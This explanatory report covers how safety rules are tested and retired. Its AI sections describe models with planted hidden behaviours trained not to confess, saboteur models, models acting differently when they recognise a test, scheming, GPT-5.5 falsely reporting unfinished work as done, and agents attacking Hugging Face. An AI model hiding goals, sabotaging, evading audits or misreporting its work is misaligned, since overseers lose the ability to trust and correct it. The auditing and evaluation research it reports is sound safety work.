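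Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can take their place. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to compare methods of investigation on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3, training some copies on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

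The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool used a helper model to write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, and it raised that share to 58.0%.

The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% in the easiest group, but no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest. With a sensitivity of 86.6%, a clean audit would reduce a 20% probability of hidden behaviour to about 3%, but with a sensitivity of 22.2%, it would reduce it only to about 16%.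 A developer who tried the tool only on the easiest models could therefore become far too confident. These success rates also overstate sensitivity, because an agent that always makes ten guesses would list ten suspicions about a healthy model too.

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent then misused. In one case, summaries of test conversations described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Developers therefore need to test the whole investigation, including whoever interprets the results.

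*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result supports only the claim that the audit can catch overt saboteurs. Even for those, catching three out of three is compatible with an audit that would catch as few as 37% of them.

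### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops gradually over a long training run might be more spread out.

But planted faults can also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. When researchers directly train a model to do badly on tests, it may do so without writing out any reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decided on its own to hide its abilities might reveal the plan in its reasoning, or might resist investigation more cleverly. So developers can't just adjust their estimate of sensitivity in one direction.

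Testers can plant faults by several methods and base their claims on the group that is hardest to detect. They can also try the test on older models in which somebody later found a natural fault, such as the tricks that Baker and colleagues saw during OpenAI's training. That check is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out the natural faults that nobody has found.

The test must also resemble ordinary use, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how often an automated audit of cheating passed as real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier audits, but most of the improved conversations still didn't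 pass as real.

### When a safety score measures ability

A test can be sensitive and reliable but measure the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure anything besides general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. In every case, a higher benchmark score means a safer result:

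| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
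| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore report better safety scores just by training a larger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The choice of formula can be enough to cause the problem. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose that model A is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while model B is 100% confident and right 95% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is not. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%:

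A: (0.60 − 0.60)² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

B: (1.00 − 0.95)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05

B gets a much better score because it is more accurate. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that used only the gap.

When benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability, a better score on a newer model is poor evidence for whatever safety rule its developers followed. The correlation doesn't make the benchmark worthless, since more capable models may really have fewer misconceptions. To test the rule itself, developers can train the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues warn, however, that researchers have often abandoned such controls once a benchmark became popular.

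A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. Correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that two older tests, ANLI for language and ImageNet-A for images, may once have measured something distinct from ability, although scores on both now correlate closely with it. The chat models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so developers should recalculate the correlations before relying on them for current models.

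### How a rule becomes a claim of safety

Companies in aviation, nuclear power and several other industries write safety cases for their systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. These arguments often rely on a rule of thumb. For example, a developer might show that no grader saw a model's reasoning, and claim that a monitor would therefore notice a harmful plan. If the rule connecting the evidence to the claim is wrong, the claim can be false even when the evidence is true.

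The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows what can happen when people assume the conclusion they are supposed to test. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But much of that record came from younger aircraft that the air force used less heavily.

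Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks without proper treatment, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write it, and few knew it existed. He called military safety cases in general self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to show that equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe.

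Nancy Leveson, the software safety researcher who tested N-version programming with John Knight, made similar criticisms in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Defenders of safety cases accept some of them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies write safety cases only after finishing a product, but take seriously the risk that writers will look only for favourable evidence. Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that published North Sea data don't support her statement about offshore oil and gas, and that she gives too much weight to the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave also considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but wants to rename them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming safety.

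Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that the writers of a safety case look for two kinds of contrary evidence after each step in the argument. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the writers had called impossible. An undercutting challenge weakens the link between evidence and claim, for example by showing that engineers tested only new equipment. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump but doesn't compare its results with those of ordinary safety cases. The method is a sensible remedy for the Nimrod's problems, but it is also a rule of thumb that nobody has tested against a comparison set.

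AI developers have begun to adopt similar checks. One item on a checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is whether the writers have looked for evidence against their claim. Outside reviewers can help too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme (secretly pursue its own goals). The reviewers attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to the company.

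### Evidence that shares a hidden error

Challenging each claim separately may not reveal a mistake that many of them share. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. In their example, the agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers all assume the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten could mislead.

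Suppose that the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds of scheming, 1 to 4, by (1/2)¹⁰. The chance falls to about 0.02%. But suppose that readers still see a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no information. The chance of scheming is then

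0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

That is about 80 times as high, even though the papers contain no calculation errors. A study that tested the theory would be much more useful than an eleventh paper that also relied on it, which would hardly change the result.

Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a worse problem among AI agents than among human researchers, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. If developers train the agents to win people's approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents may also make errors that reviewers don't expect, such as naming a test file in a way that lets the model recognize it is being tested. And they can produce far more research than people have time to check.

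Bowkis and colleagues support this mainly by argument, although they cite examples of current models misreporting their own work. In 29% of its attempts at impossible programming tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. They also propose an experiment, much like an auditing game, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

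### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

AI can also write a persuasive safety case that the person approving it doesn't understand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes making that person's understanding part of the evidence. They would have to understand the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, they would show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and would list what remains unclear and whether it matters.

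A separate document would justify the understanding itself. Its writers would check that the argument is consistent, rests on facts and fits what outsiders know. They would also list its simplifications and explain why each is close enough to the truth for the decision being made. For example, an engineer who assumed that a program fails at a constant rate would have to defend that assumption.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the decision as well as the safety argument. Prediction is probably the most useful of the five abilities to test, because an experiment can show that a prediction is wrong, while a fluent explanation can be wrong without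 anyone noticing.

Tests of the decision-maker's understanding exist, but nobody has taken them yet. To find out whether the tests are useful, researchers could plant errors in several safety cases and see whether high scorers find more of them than low scorers.

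## When and how should a rule be retired?

To retire a rule is to withdraw, narrow or replace it because of evidence or changed conditions. A rule that fails a test stays in use until someone with authority believes the result and acts on it. One large trial overturned a common rule in cardiology, but a rule about passwords survived for years after researchers had found it inadequate. Lawmakers now face a similar decision about AI laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

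### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for sudden death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Doctors used the beats as a proxy for danger, reasoning that patients with fewer of them would be less likely to die.

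The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987. Doctors first gave each patient drugs openly to find out whether they suppressed the extra beats. According to Veeva's record of the trial, only patients who responded went on to the main stage, which assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. Journal Watch gives the total deaths in the final analysis, after an average of ten months:

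| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs, even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats as doctors intended.

Doctors had not noticed this in ordinary practice, partly because they got quick feedback on the proxy and poor feedback on deaths. A heart monitor could show within days that a drug was suppressing the beats. When a patient died months later, the earlier heart attack was an obvious explanation. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 25 such patients would expect 2.1 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.9 without them. But more than a third of such doctors using the drugs would see at most one death, and about a fifth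 of those not using them would see at least two.

Combining many doctors' records might not have helped without a fair comparison group. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, a lower rate than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors. Anyone who compared the trial's treated patients with those earlier patients would therefore have underestimated the harm. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle the question, according to Wiki Journal Club. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* cites safety data from 1980 and 1985 that had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease.

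Doctors then applied the new prohibition too broadly as well. CAST had enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), the results justified a warning for patients like these, but doctors extended it without direct evidence to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) adds that researchers excluded such patients from later trials. The prohibition may be right for some of these patients, but it kept researchers from collecting the data that could show where it is wrong.

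### Complex passwords

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote guidance on passwords that organizations around the world copied. He credited a password with 6 extra bits of strength, which means 64 times as many guesses to crack it, if the user had to include capitals and non-letter characters. Many organizations also made people change their passwords every few months. Burr had few real passwords to study, and later said he regretted much of the advice.

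Researchers got better data when hackers leaked millions of passwords. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues attacked large sets of leaked passwords and found that NIST's formula poorly predicted how well they resisted guessing. People tend to meet the requirements in predictable ways, for example by putting a capital at the start and a digit at the end. In 2011 Saranga Komanduri and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 5,000 people created passwords under different policies. People whose only requirement was to use 16 characters chose stronger passwords, by the researchers' estimate, than people who had to fit several types of character into eight.

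In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied regular password changes using over 7,700 old accounts at a university that required a new password every three months. Someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one within five tries for 17% of accounts. With a scrambled copy of the next password to test guesses against, a computer could find it within three seconds for 41%.

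Even if people chose a completely new random password every time, regular changes would help less than you might expect. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in exactly a year. Without changes, the attack always succeeds. If the user changes the password every quarter, the attacker covers a quarter of the possibilities before each change and succeeds with probability

1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 68%

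More frequent changes never reduce this below about 63%. In 2015, Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot concluded from a similar analysis that forced changes bring a minor benefit at best.

NIST reversed its advice in 2017, saying that organizations should not require passwords to mix character types or change periodically. The current version, from 2025, prohibits both requirements. Passwords need at least 15 characters if they are the only protection, or eight if the user must also pass a second check, such as a code from a phone. Organizations must reject common or leaked passwords and force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen one.

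Many organizations kept the old rules. Microsoft removed regular password changes from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, two years after NIST's reversal. In 2022 Kevin Lee, Sten Sjöberg and Arvind Narayanan found that 45% of 120 leading websites still required particular types of characters, and only 13% followed all the relevant best practices. The payment card industry's 2022 standard still called for a change every 90 days on some accounts protected only by a password. One probable reason is that organizations had written the old advice into contracts and audit checklists, which NIST doesn't control. A security manager who drops a familiar rule also risks being blamed for the next break-in.

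The evidence against requiring regular password changes is stronger than the evidence against requiring complexity. Requiring a symbol can make a short password somewhat harder to guess, but requiring longer passwords and rejecting common ones helps more and causes less trouble.

### How common are reversals?

In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) went through more than 3,000 trials in JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine to find other medical practices that trials had overturned, as happened with the heartbeat rule. They counted a reversal when a trial found that a practice already in use was no better than an older or less intensive one. Heart disease accounted for about a fifth of the 396 reversals, more than any other field.

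The reversals amount to about 13% of the trials, but many of those trials tested new treatments, so 13% is not the failure rate of established practices. *A Decade of Reversal*, an earlier review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013), counted tests of established practices separately. In ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine, 363 articles tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

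Even 40% is probably a poor estimate for medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and editors of leading journals like surprising results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers test half of those but only 8% of the 900 that do. They will test 50 bad practices and 72 good ones, so 41% of the tested practices will fail even though only 10% of all practices are bad. A single trial can also give the wrong result. Still, the reviews show that hundreds of practices entered routine use and later failed a serious test. Long use by competent professionals is therefore weak evidence that a practice works.

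### Training compute as a proxy for danger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

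At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model with about 290 billion parameters, and 10²⁶ to train one with about 910 billion.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used 10²⁶ for its main reporting requirement. Compute appealed to lawmakers because bigger training runs had usually produced more capable models, and because developers can estimate it before training starts. A high threshold also spares universities and most small companies. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not as a measure of a model's risk. Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for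 the thresholds to work well.

Hooker's objection now has more force. In early 2025, according to a note by Ethan Mollick that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less" and reports that the figures include reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir_Nesov points out that "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

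A developer that never trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under SB 53 as a frontier developer, however capable its models are. A developer that has exceeded the threshold once remains covered, but it doesn't have to publish the law's frontier model report for new models below the threshold. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers many of these Claude models.

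California has reasonable grounds to leave its threshold alone for now. Kaplan's statement concerns one company and doesn't give a figure for each model. The largest training runs may still be the most likely to produce unfamiliar abilities, and the threshold catches those runs. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies and warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective ones.

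Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would bring more of today's leading models under the law and match the EU. The revenue test would still protect small companies from the heaviest duties. But the new threshold would also go out of date. Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁵ in just over two years. Cheaper chips would also let more developers exceed any fixed threshold. Lawmakers can't choose a sensible number until they decide which models they want to cover. They would have to raise the threshold over time to watch only the few most powerful models, but lower it to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

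Replacing compute would require a better proxy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. Companies would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses abilities a model gains then. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measures could reveal a dangerous situation inside a company, but they don't identify which model is dangerous. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what lawmakers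 care about, but the results come after much of the training is done, and a model may hide what it can do.

California could lower its compute threshold and keep it as an early filter, while also covering any model below it that scores high on tests of dangerous abilities. This would use compute to give notice before training, its best use, without treating a small training run as evidence of safety. State officials have already recommended a broader approach, with baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

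### Planning for retirement

People can make a rule easier to retire by deciding, when they adopt it, how they will retire it. Someone needs the power to change it. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer as technology advanced, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The Department of Technology must now review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In the EU, the Commission can itself amend the threshold. A body with that much power could also weaken a rule under pressure from industry, so it should have to publish its reasons for any change.

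A review date makes the owner look at the rule even when nothing has gone wrong. The rule also needs a default outcome in case the owner misses the date. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to set new thresholds by January 2027 and kept the old definition in force until it did. Keeping the old rule is the safer default when removing it could cause serious harm. If a rule is burdensome and has little evidence behind it, automatic expiry gives its supporters a reason to produce some. Rules need more frequent review when conditions change faster. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which a state office would each quarter adjust limits on the compute used for AI self-improvement.

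Some evidence should reopen a rule before its next review. The rule's owner can write down in advance what would count, such as a model below the compute threshold matching one above it on a test of dangerous abilities. NIST could have named a similar condition for passwords, such as a study showing that people's new passwords are easy to guess from their old ones. The study by Zhang and colleagues would have met that condition seven years before the reversal.

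To notice such evidence, the owner needs a record of exceptions, both cases where people broke the rule safely and cases where harm occurred outside its scope. California's reporting system missed an important case of the second kind. The state said that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The owner can't find out what a rule leaves out from a record of only the incidents it already covers.

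People should also test a replacement before they rely on it. When the CAST investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, they kept comparing the third drug, moricizine, with a placebo. In the next stage of the trial, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it. Doctors who had switched to moricizine would have replaced one harmful treatment with another. A replacement can also be too cautious, as toxicologists found when they adopted a new starting-dose rule after TGN1412.

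Regulators could test a new AI threshold the same way as any other rule. For a year they might apply both the compute threshold and a test of dangerous abilities, then examine the models that only one of them flagged. The compute threshold would stay in force in the meantime.

### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer does not let him until he can explain what the fence is for. Bridge engineers made the first reformer's mistake with the stays that John Roebling had added to resist the wind.

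The history of password changes shows how finding the original purpose can help people retire a rule safely. A US Department of Defense guideline of 1985 related a password's lifetime to the chance that someone would guess it:

chance of a correct guess = lifetime × guesses per unit of time / number of possible passwords

Eight random lowercase letters give 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords. An attacker making ten guesses a minute over a telephone line would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of success in a year, and halving the password's lifetime would halve that chance. This reasoning for regular password changes was sound when passwords were random and guessing was slow. But an attacker who steals a file of poorly scrambled passwords may be able to test ten billion a second, and at that rate would try all 209 billion in about 21 seconds, too fast for any practical schedule of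 changes to help. Slow guessing is still a threat, but NIST deals with it by limiting an account to 100 failed attempts in a row.

Knowing a rule's purpose isn't enough to justify keeping it, however. Cardiologists could explain why they suppressed extra heartbeats, and patients died because the explanation was wrong. Chesterton's advice can also protect a bad rule indefinitely if nobody recorded the reason for adopting it or there was never a good one. People who want to remove such a rule should search seriously for its purpose, but they can't be expected to find one that may not exist.

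If the search fails, engineers can suspend the rule in a small part of the system where they can quickly restore it. This works well for rules that prevent frequent, visible faults, but it provides little evidence about rules that prevent rare disasters. If ten chemical plants drop an unexplained precaution for a year and none has an accident, each plant's yearly chance of an accident without it could still be as high as about one in four. When the precaution is cheap and the possible accident is severe, the plants should keep it while engineers study the design to look for the hazard.
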